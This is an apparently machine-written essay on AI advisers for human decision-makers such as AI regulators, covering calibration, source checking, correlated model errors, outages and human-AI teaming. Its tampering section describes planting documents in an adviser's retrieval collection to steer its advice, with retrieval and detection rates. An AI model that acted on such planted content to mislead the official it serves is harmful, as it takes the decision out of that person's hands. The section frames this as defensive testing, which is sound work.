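# AI decision support and informed human decisions as part of AI safety

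## Why better human decisions count as AI safety work

AI decision support means using an AI system to inform a choice that a person makes and answers for. The system may estimate how likely an event is, list factors that bear on the choice, lay out options or argue against a plan. People already use such advice in medicine, finance and law. It matters to AI safety researchers in particular because governments and companies have to decide when to release, restrict or withdraw powerful AI systems, and a bad decision can do great harm even if every system works as designed.

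Most AI safety research is about AI systems themselves, including whether they pursue the goals their makers intended, whether they fail under unusual conditions, and whether an operator can see a failure coming. Decision support belongs to a smaller branch called systemic safety, which aims to reduce risks from the setting in which people build and use AI.

### The argument

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) contains an early case for treating better human decisions as safety work. The paper is a research agenda for machine learning (ML), the family of methods behind today's AI. Under systemic safety, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed work on cybersecurity, because an attacker who breaks into the surrounding software can take control of a well-behaved model. They also proposed work to improve decisions by political leaders and military command centres,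 though they called this work speculative. They reasoned that institutions may come to direct the most powerful ML systems, and that reliable systems will not ensure safety if those institutions choose badly. Safe systems "must still be used safely", as Hendrycks (2023) wrote in a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The paper cites nuclear weapons as a precedent: the weapons were reliable, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence during the Cold War led to several close calls. It adds that the most pivotal decisions are made during crises, and that as militaries adopt ML, future crises may be just as dangerous.

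The paper proposes tools with two functions. The first is forecasting, which here means assigning probabilities to political, medical or industrial events over the coming months or years. Leaders already rely on human forecasts, and an ML system might improve on them because it can take in more information, work faster and weigh more perspectives, and has no party loyalty. Researchers could test such a system by giving it only the data available before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts the event.

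The other function is raising crucial considerations, which helps people find questions they have not yet thought to put to a forecaster. An AI adviser might bring up similar past cases or base rates (how often such things happen in general). Later versions might identify who stands to lose, suggest alternatives and note trade-offs. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the two functions together would correct misperceptions and make rash decisions and accidental escalation less likely. They also warned that people might rely too heavily on a forecasting tool, and that a badly presented forecast might encourage them to take risks.

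Later writers have widened the case beyond crises. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, still stresses assistants that make sense of fast-moving situations. But Forethought's *Design Sketches* start from the everyday problem that decision-makers know less than they could because learning takes effort and attention is scarce. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, choices that once took years may have to be made in months.

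### How far the Cold War comparison goes

The 1983 war scare illustrates the argument well. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a top-secret 1990 review in which a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The danger came from how one government interpreted the other's behavior, not from a weapon malfunction.

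Other close calls did involve faulty technology, but the faults were in the warning systems rather than the weapons. In November 1979 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, falsely reported a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Three more false alarms followed in 1980, which UPI (2019) attributes to a failed computer chip and faulty message design. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled the launch of several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. These warning systems were about the closest thing the Cold War had to a machine that advises a decision-maker.

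*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study of near nuclear use by the London policy institute Chatham House, found that individual judgement had "saved the day" on several occasions, often in disobedience of protocol. A later paper on nuclear decision-making, Chatham House (2022), repeated this finding. These cases are good evidence that human decisions can make a dependable technology dangerous or keep it from becoming so. They are much weaker evidence that a machine adviser would have helped, since safety sometimes depended on people who disbelieved a machine. An officer who had learned to trust the warning system might have done worse than Petrov. But the 2014 study also found that leaders depended on error-prone data and had too little time to become fully informed. An adviser that could tell them how often such alarms had proved false would have been useful.

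### An invented case, and some terms

In an invented example, an official at a national AI regulator receives an incident report and has two days to decide whether to order an AI model withdrawn. According to the report, the model was running a company's computer network when it entered another firm's systems without permission. The developer says the cause was a wrong setting on the customer's side. Withdrawing the model would cut off every user, including some hospitals, but doing nothing might allow a repeat. The official's AI adviser estimates a 20% chance of a second incident within a month. It also points out that if the model is withdrawn, most customers would go back to an older one with weaker safeguards. The official can order the withdrawal, impose restrictions or wait, and will have to defend the choice afterwards.

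Whether the 20% deserves any weight depends on the adviser's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. In the standard example, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, it rains on 70% of the days when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The adviser's 20% is calibrated if about one in five of the events it gives that probability happen. A second incident next week would not prove the estimate wrong, because calibration can't be judged from a single case.

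The official can err through overreliance, which is following AI advice that is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting AI advice that is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check other evidence. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly where a system informs or recommends a person's decision. Awareness may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and an official with two days and a thick file is under that kind of contextual pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also links reliance on AI tools to automation bias and to weaker critical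 thinking and memory, according to Computer Weekly.

Augmentation means that a person with an AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either the person or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. At classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

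Augmentation can be the right standard where law or ethics rules out full automation, as it may for the official's order. But a tool can meet that standard and still lead to a worse decision than the AI would have made alone.

### Where the argument could break

An AI tool leads to safer AI only if the tool is right, the person takes in its advice, the institution acts on it, and that action makes the handling of AI safer. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These figures are illustrative, and the steps surely affect one another, but showing that a model is accurate still supports only part of the argument.

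Accuracy is hard to achieve where it matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that calibration is harder on data unlike the training data, and an incident with a new kind of AI model almost by definition involves such data. Rare disasters are also hard to test for. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by Hendrycks and a co-author, lists among the criticisms of the field that forecasting benchmarks would have to span decades of historical data to measure skill at predicting extreme events. It also lists an objection from Nassim Taleb's *Antifragile* that relying on forecasts leaves people more exposed to extreme events and gives them a false sense of security. An AI adviser may also give an accurate forecast for the wrong question. A well-calibrated 20% for a repeat of the same break-in does not help much if the real danger is a different failure with the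 same cause.

Even when the tool is right, people may use its advice badly. In the hotel-review task, the AI alone was 73% accurate, but people using its advice were 69% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also poor at telling when to trust it. If so, that is a problem for the safety argument, because officials most want an adviser where they know least. Accurate advice could also encourage the risk-taking that the 2021 paper warned about. An official who would have restricted the model out of caution might read "20%" as permission to wait.

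The best evidence of trouble concerns institutions. Between 2010 and 2020, American intelligence agencies sponsored two systems for pooling forecasts from many people. One was a prediction market, where participants trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. It gathered about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. But Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, found that finished analyses cited the two systems' output only about twice a year. No agency took lasting responsibility for the market, and its funding ran out in 2020.

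The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, lack of interest in probability estimates in 56%, and ignorance of the tools' accuracy in 48%. Difficulty of use and lack of transparency, the faults an engineer would naturally try to fix, each came up in only 8%. The sample was small and everyone in it already knew the platforms, but better software would not have removed the main obstacles they described.

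City governments show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which American city departments had tested changes to letters, emails and other communications. The cities adopted 27% of the tested ideas. The strength of the evidence made little difference, as they adopted 30% of the ideas with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those with no benefit or a negative effect, a gap well within chance. They were much more likely to adopt an idea if the trial had altered an existing communication (67%) than if it had created a new one (12%), which DellaVigna and colleagues attribute mainly to organisational inertia. Changing a city letter is very different from ordering the withdrawal of an AI model, but the result suggests that regulators are more likely to use an adviser built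 into a procedure they already follow than one offered as a separate service.

The 2021 paper offers the Cold War precedent, but no measurements, as evidence that better-informed action makes AI safer. Better-informed action won't make AI safer if the people using the tool want something other than safety. 80,000 Hours concedes that groups with better forecasting could use it to gain an illegitimate advantage over others or, in the extreme case, to seize power. It replies that malicious actors are fairly uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed coordination.

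That reply is important, but competition complicates it even when nobody is malicious. The 2022 forum post suggests that good forecasts could prevent hasty releases by companies that wrongly believe a rival is ahead. That is true, but when the rival really is ahead, an accurate forecast gives the company a reason to hurry.

### Was it worth working on?

In the forum post, Hendrycks and the co-author rated each research area from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Decision-making, listed as "ML for Improving Epistemics", got two for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. They wrote that it could help people develop and deploy AI well but "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own". Honest AI got three dots for importance. Decision-making scored high on neglectedness because few people cared about expert forecasting,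 let alone forecasting by machine. On tractability, they judged the task "fairly outside the capabilities of current models", which is no longer true. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems had probably matched elite human forecasters on the institute's benchmark by July 2026.

Opinions differ widely on how many people should do this work. 80,000 Hours would like perhaps a few hundred more. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on speeding up beneficial AI applications, though it counted automated safety research and pandemic monitoring as such applications.

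The main concern in the post was that such work might also speed up AI in general. One criticism it lists is that "the essence of intelligence is prediction". If that is true, a method that produces better forecasts may produce a more capable system overall. 80,000 Hours notes that forecasting skill could improve an AI's planning, and that systems that plan very well might disempower people. The post therefore called the whole area tentative and advised against any project that appeared to be advancing general capabilities. It said the danger would probably be manageable, because much of the work is engineering around existing models and forecasting skill seems only loosely tied to general intelligence, at least in people.

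80,000 Hours adds that any extra boost to AI progress would be tiny compared with the billions already going into general AI. That is plausible, but it may strengthen another objection the profile considers, that companies will build these tools anyway. If outside effort is too small to speed up AI, it may also be too small to bring the tools forward by much, unless it goes to work that lacks commercial funding. The profile gives the example of forecasting, where financial traders will pay for some of the work but many other questions have no such customer.

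The capabilities worry also applies most strongly to one of the four steps, making the tool accurate. Helping the official see when the 20% is unreliable, or giving the regulator a procedure for using it, adds little or nothing to what AI systems can do. The intelligence agencies' experience suggests that such work can determine whether anyone uses an accurate forecast.

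## Setting the safety requirements for an AI adviser

An office cannot test whether an AI adviser is safe until it has decided what the adviser is for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say an organisation should first settle the system's purpose, its likely users, its safety goals and how much risk is acceptable. They also point out that most AI risk standards address narrow systems, which do one job. Officials can ask a general-purpose adviser anything, so the regulator in the invented example would have to decide for itself what the adviser may be used for, perhaps by approving it only for decisions about AI incidents.

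Within that boundary, "safe" can be defined as seven properties, each with a test that the adviser passes or fails. The regulator should set the limits for passing before it sees any results.

| Requirement | Definition | Failure it prevents | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unusual cases | The advice stays right in cases unlike most of the training data | A good average hides errors in the cases that do most harm | Score each type of case separately; fail if any severe type falls below its own minimum |
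| Calibration | Stated probabilities match how often events occur | The official takes a guess for a firm estimate | Use questions with known outcomes; fail if events rated near 20% happen much more or less often than that |
| Traceable sources | Each factual claim leads to a source that exists, is current and supports it | The official acts on invented, outdated or misread evidence | Open a random sample of citations; fail if too many miss any of the three checks |
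| Resistance to tampering | Planted or altered documents do not change the advice | An outsider steers the decision | Plant documents in a copy of the collection; fail if the advice changes too often |
| No hidden lean | The adviser does not quietly favour one of several defensible options | The adviser settles a choice that belongs to the official | Use cases on which experts divide evenly; fail if the adviser keeps taking the same side |
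| Independence | The adviser's errors differ from those of other advisers | An office counts a shared error as confirmation | Give all the advisers the same questions; fail if they are wrong together too often |
| Workable fallback | Staff can decide in time without the tool | An outage delays or prevents a decision | Switch the tool off without warning in an exercise; fail if staff miss the deadline |

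The adviser has to pass each test separately, because a good calibration score does not help an official whose adviser has cited a withdrawn rule.

### Unusual cases

Suppose that 980 of every 1,000 incident reports are routine and 20 describe something new. Adviser A is right on 99% of the routine reports and 30% of the new ones. Adviser B is right on 96% of the routine reports and 80% of the new ones. A has the better average, 97.6% against 95.7%, but it gets 14 of the 20 new incidents wrong, while B gets only 4 wrong. If a mistake about a new kind of incident does 100 times as much harm as a mistake about a routine one, A's mistakes do about three times as much harm as B's.

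The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes test data that would expose this. The data would divide a task into scenarios and include how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then aim to keep the risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a set limit under a range of assumptions about how common each scenario is. They need a range because nobody knows how many of next year's incidents will be new. In the example, B is more accurate than A even on average once new incidents exceed about 6% of the total. Few public data sets of this kind exist.

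*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested twelve models on official medical guidance that had been reversed, such as the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. The models were nearly perfect on reversals that had happened years before their training. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for a small open model and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may have been harder, but a single score for "medical knowledge" would have hidden the gap.

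A regulator would struggle to find enough unusual cases to test an AI adviser. An adviser that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true error rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 correct answers out of 59, and no regulator has records of 59 unprecedented incidents. The regulator would have to write scenarios, preferably with people who did not build the adviser, but success on invented cases is weaker evidence than success on real ones.

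### Traceable sources

The adviser in the example claims that most customers would go back to an older model with weaker safeguards. The official needs to know what this claim is based on, and checking that takes three steps.

The easiest check is whether the source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 53,000 links from ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, which suggests that the pages never existed. Here too, averages hide large differences between subjects. In a second set of questions, 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in mathematics and 17% in healthcare and medicine. When three models were given a tool for checking their own links, confirmed dead links fell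 below 1%, although paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left another 10–20% unclassified. A regulator can reasonably demand that almost every link works.

Checking that a source is current is harder. Many advisers use retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Ahmed and colleagues gave models a genuine but outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Two smaller open models switched to wrong answers 30% and 37% of the time when given only the document, and 66% and 75% of the time when also told to follow it. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they seem to accept whatever documents they receive.

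Dates alone helped little, but one large model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases once the researchers stated when the old guidance had stopped applying. The regulator should therefore require that its document collection include both when each rule or finding appeared and when it stopped applying, and should put someone in charge of keeping that record.

An adviser also has to look up whether a scientific paper has been retracted, because its training is a poor guide. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers are in one collection of scientific text for training AI. For 79% of a checked sample of those papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without web access on 161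 prominent retracted articles. Each model wrongly labelled the article as not retracted in more than 80% of cases.

AI systems most often fail the third check, whether the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined cited reports from 14 models. Among the leading models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Careless placement of citations may explain part of this, since the study applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage. More searching made the problem worse. As the number of searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of references is therefore no sign of careful work, and somebody has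 to open the pages to check that they support the claims.

Even an up-to-date page that supports a claim may be unreliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, no benchmark yet checks every step from a claim to the reliability of its source.

### Tampering

Anyone who can add a document to the adviser's collection may be able to change its advice. Retrieval software picks the documents that best match a question, so an attacker needs only a few that match well. In a *CamoDocs* (2026) experiment, researchers planted 1,000 documents in a collection of 5.2 million, about 0.019% of the total. With no defence in place, the software retrieved more than 92% of the planted documents. A retrieved forgery may not change the advice, because the model may also see genuine documents that contradict it. But if an outdated guideline can change a model's advice,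 a well-written forgery probably can too.

People are unreliable at spotting poisoned documents. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten readers with experience of language research flagged 57% of the documents from an older poisoning method but only 15% of those from a new one. Software does better but raises false alarms. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught 88% of poisoned cases and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. When the system retrieved ten documents per question instead of five, the detector caught 99%, but false alarms rose to 58%.

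It is probably better to control who can add documents. The regulator could keep a closed collection, take each text directly from the body that issued it and log every change. But some documents have to come from outside, including the developer's account of the incident, and the developer has a strong interest in what the adviser concludes. Testers should therefore plant misleading passages in incident reports as well as in the reference collection.

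### Independence

Suppose that regulators in five countries face the same yes-or-no question about the AI model, and that each consults an adviser that is right 80% of the time. If the advisers err independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942,

or about 94%. If the five advisers are copies of one model with identical errors, the majority is right only when that model is right, which is 80% of the time.

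Unanimous agreement is also stronger evidence when the advisers are independent. Five independent advisers all agree about a third of the time and are then right 99.9% of the time, whereas five identical copies always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. If the advisers are copies, a regulator who calls the other four and hears the same answer learns nothing from the agreement.

Real copies of a model vary slightly from run to run, but not enough for extra copies to help much. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model traded forecasts. Together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and their accuracy (67.6%) was no better than a single copy's (70.2%).

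Buying from different companies helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. The majority was right on 72% of items, where independent judges with the same individual skill would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, against an expected 99.99%.

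Other fields show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three rival models, now old, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

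Some shared error may be normal because some questions are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main data set, or 14% with a finer measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what one assumes independence looks like. That is a good reason to be cautious about any single figure, but it doesn't remove the problem with the panels. Whatever the cause, a regulator who gets the same wrong answer from two advisers is no better off.

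*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates how often each model errs from how far their errors overlap, which together determine how often they share a wrong answer. If one adviser wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if the errors overlap completely. Among the 15 open models tested, choosing a partner from a different family reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states, and did not fall with another. A more accurate second adviser may therefore be a better choice than one from a different model family.

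Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no answer key. The tester puts a claim and its opposite to both advisers, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both advisers accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The test misses cases where both advisers accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the regulator also needs questions with known answers, and should count how often all the advisers fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. This was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

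The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, warned in October 2025 that widespread use of the same AI models by financial institutions could lead to herd-like behaviour, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system where 21 of the AI agents build portfolios by different methods, warns that a shared base model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". There is little evidence so far that shared model errors have spread to people. Spiro found no detectable effect among users of a forecasting website, but these users are unusually skilled and the study could easily have missed a small effect.

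The official's own judgement may be the easiest source of independence to obtain. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of combining people and AI across ten data sets. Collecting the person's judgement and the AI's separately, with another person to break ties, gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. The official could write down a provisional view before reading the adviser's.

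### When the tool is unavailable

AI advisers can also go offline at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini were all practically unavailable for a few hours, according to Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). A contract with a second provider would not have helped much that afternoon. Two months later, a Microsoft outage interrupted Copilot, email and Teams, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. An office that planned to email its experts whenever Copilot failed would have lost both the assistant and its backup.

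An official with two days to decide can wait out a three-hour outage, but one with only an hour needs a fallback. The fallback should include a printed or offline copy of the main rules, telephone numbers, a default action if time runs out, and staff who can still do the work without the AI.

### Conflicts between requirements

An adviser that never gave a definite answer could pass most safety tests, but it would be useless. The poisoning detector can be used to quantify the trade-off between caution and usefulness. If one case in 1,000 is poisoned, then over 10,000 cases the ten-document version catches about one more poisoned case than the five-document version and raises about 4,500 more false alarms. The ten-document version is therefore worth using only if one missed case would do more harm than roughly 4,000 needless checks. That is unlikely for a question about a filing deadline,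 but quite possible for an order that could cut off hospitals. Even then, officials who see alarms on more than half of all clean cases may stop reading the alarms.

The National Academies report describes a related problem. A single model that has to be robust to every change in conditions may become so conservative that it performs badly. The report suggests combining several models or switching between them, so that the whole system doesn't have to be as cautious as the most dangerous case requires.

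Keeping sources current can also make tampering easier. An adviser with live web search can find out that a paper has been retracted, but it can also pick up a page recently written to mislead it. For a high-stakes decision, the regulator could use live search only to flag documents that may be out of date, and base the advice on the closed collection. The adviser would then sometimes be slower to pick up real news, which is a serious drawback while an incident is unfolding.

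The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation document for banks and other financial institutions, would settle such conflicts by proportionality, with stronger safeguards where AI supports critical functions and fewer or lighter ones where the risk is low. The principle suits a regulator too, but someone must judge the stakes before anyone has studied the case. A report that looks routine may be the first sign of a new kind of failure. It would be safer to start with the requirements for the worst plausible outcome and relax them once a person has read the report and confirmed that it is routine.

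## Measuring whether the tool helps and deciding who decides

An adviser could pass all seven tests without improving officials' decisions. To find out whether it helps, the regulator needs three scores on the same past cases: how often officials are right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often officials are right after seeing the AI's advice.

Suppose the question is whether a second incident followed within a month. Officials alone are right in 70 of 100 past cases, the AI alone in 85, and officials with the AI in 80. A study that left out the AI's own score would show a ten-point gain and make the tool look like a success. With all three scores, the regulator can see that the tool augments its officials, but that the AI alone would have been right in five more cases than officials using it.

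### How a person can improve on the AI, or spoil it

Let p be how often the AI is right. Let a be how often the person ends up right when the AI is right, and b how often the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The AI is right in a share p of cases, and the person keeps a of those. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − p, and the person rescues b of those. So

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Subtracting p, the AI's own score, leaves (1 − p)·b − p·(1 − a). This is the share of cases in which the person repairs an AI error, minus the share in which the person spoils a right answer. The team beats the AI only if

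(1 − p)·b > p·(1 − a).

For a person who ends up right in 95% of the cases where the AI is right (a = 0.95), the table shows how many of the AI's errors they must correct to break even.

| AI's accuracy (p) | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Share of AI errors to repair (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
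| 98% | 20 | 49 | Impossible |

With the 80% AI, b must exceed 0.20, which a moderately alert person might manage. With the 95% AI, b must exceed 0.95, so the person has to catch nearly every mistake. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 95.2%, even catching every mistake isn't enough unless the person also spoils fewer right answers. The threshold rises even if the person is as skilled as before, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

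*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of people who combine their own information with an AI's. In the model, a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone only when the AI is strong enough to help but not so strong that it would be better to bypass the person. This range of AI strength narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's, because the people in the model misuse the AI's advice by ignoring the overlap.

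The formula also applies to the hotel-review and bird tasks described earlier, from the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. On the hotel reviews, the team scored four points below the AI, so people spoiled four more answers than they repaired for every 100 reviews. On the bird images, the team scored 17 points above the AI, so people must have repaired at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, or 63%, even if they spoiled none of its correct answers.

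A regulator that measures only how often officials follow the adviser learns very little about whether it helps, although that rate is easy to log. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. The team's accuracy can range from 33.3%, if people override the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they override it only when it is wrong.

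Even a and b don't show whether a person who agreed with a right answer already knew it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which recorded people's own judgements before showing them the advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the two differed, and count how often people switched to a right answer and how often they rejected a wrong one. The provisional view suggested earlier would give the regulator the same data with little extra work. But 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices and 7 used a simulated AI, so they are weak evidence of how many errors a trained official would catch.

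### The average result

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with generative AI. AI agents keep it up to date by searching for new papers, reading them and extracting the results. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

To combine experiments that measured different things, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a slight reduction because small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of about 5 points. The conversion puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, but a gain in speed may matter much less to a regulator than an equal gain in accuracy.

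Augmentation had a g of 0.53, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Synergy had a g of −0.35, so on average the team did worse than its better member did alone. The synergy figure is based on only 171 results because more than nine in ten comparisons had no score for the AI alone.

The same group's 2024 analysis, which covered mostly non-generative AI and almost entirely different studies, gave 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The drop in synergy to −0.35 in 2026 doesn't show that teams are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap widely (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026) and the 2026 figure shrank to −0.20 when the researchers excluded outlying experiments. There is also no sign that generative AI has solved the problem.

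The synergy figures may slightly understate synergy, because they compare the team with the better of two measured scores, and that score is partly due to luck. A manager who had to choose between the person and the AI in advance would also sometimes pick the worse performer. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they acknowledge that although a model from another company agreed with most of the agents' decisions, different models can make similar errors.

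An average over such different experiments is a poor guide for any one office, so it helps to know which features of a task went with better results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found synergy where people were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46) and losses where the AI was better (g = −0.54), as one would expect from the formula. They also found losses in decision tasks (g = −0.27), where people choose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when choosing between withdrawal, restrictions and waiting. Creation tasks, such as writing, showed a gain (g = 0.19) that could have been due to chance.

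In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it outperformed them, which happened mostly in decision tasks. People may therefore add least to a tool on the tasks where it helps them most. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when people and AI handled different parts of the job. AI explanations were associated with greater augmentation, whereas they had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis.

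These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features occur together, so an experiment that divides the work may also have better-trained participants. Dividing the work is promising but needs to be tested in controlled experiments. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had assigned separate subtasks in advance.

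### Sending each case to a person or the AI

If people are right on some cases that the AI gets wrong, an office could try to give each case to whichever of the two, person or AI, is more likely to be right. This is called routing. Usually, the AI's answer stands if its stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a person decides.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on 1,586 questions about specialist knowledge, factual searches, long documents and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people from a pool of 420 recruited online also answered each question. The researchers set the routing thresholds using 634 of the questions and measured the results on the other 952.

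On those 952 questions, the AI alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of the people scored 49.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%. The rule's gain over the AI alone was 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. This may well be chance, since the study had only about a 5% probability of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have added only about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The routing rules achieved almost none of that gain. One rule sent a question to people whenever the AI's confidence was low, another did so only if the people were also confident, and a third compared the two confidence levels. Every version left at least 93% of the questions to the AI.

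Routing questions to people based on the AI's confidence failed partly because routing helps only when the AI is wrong and the person is right. Low confidence identifies, at best, the questions the AI gets wrong, and many of those were hard for everyone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the AI scored 19.3% and the people 12.5%, so people mostly got the questions the AI had failed wrong too.

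Calibration doesn't solve this either. An adviser that is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing because it never varies. Routing requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin flip. The best method Xu and colleagues tried reached 81% on a mixed set of hard questions, but all of their methods scored about 50% on the questions about deceptive AI.

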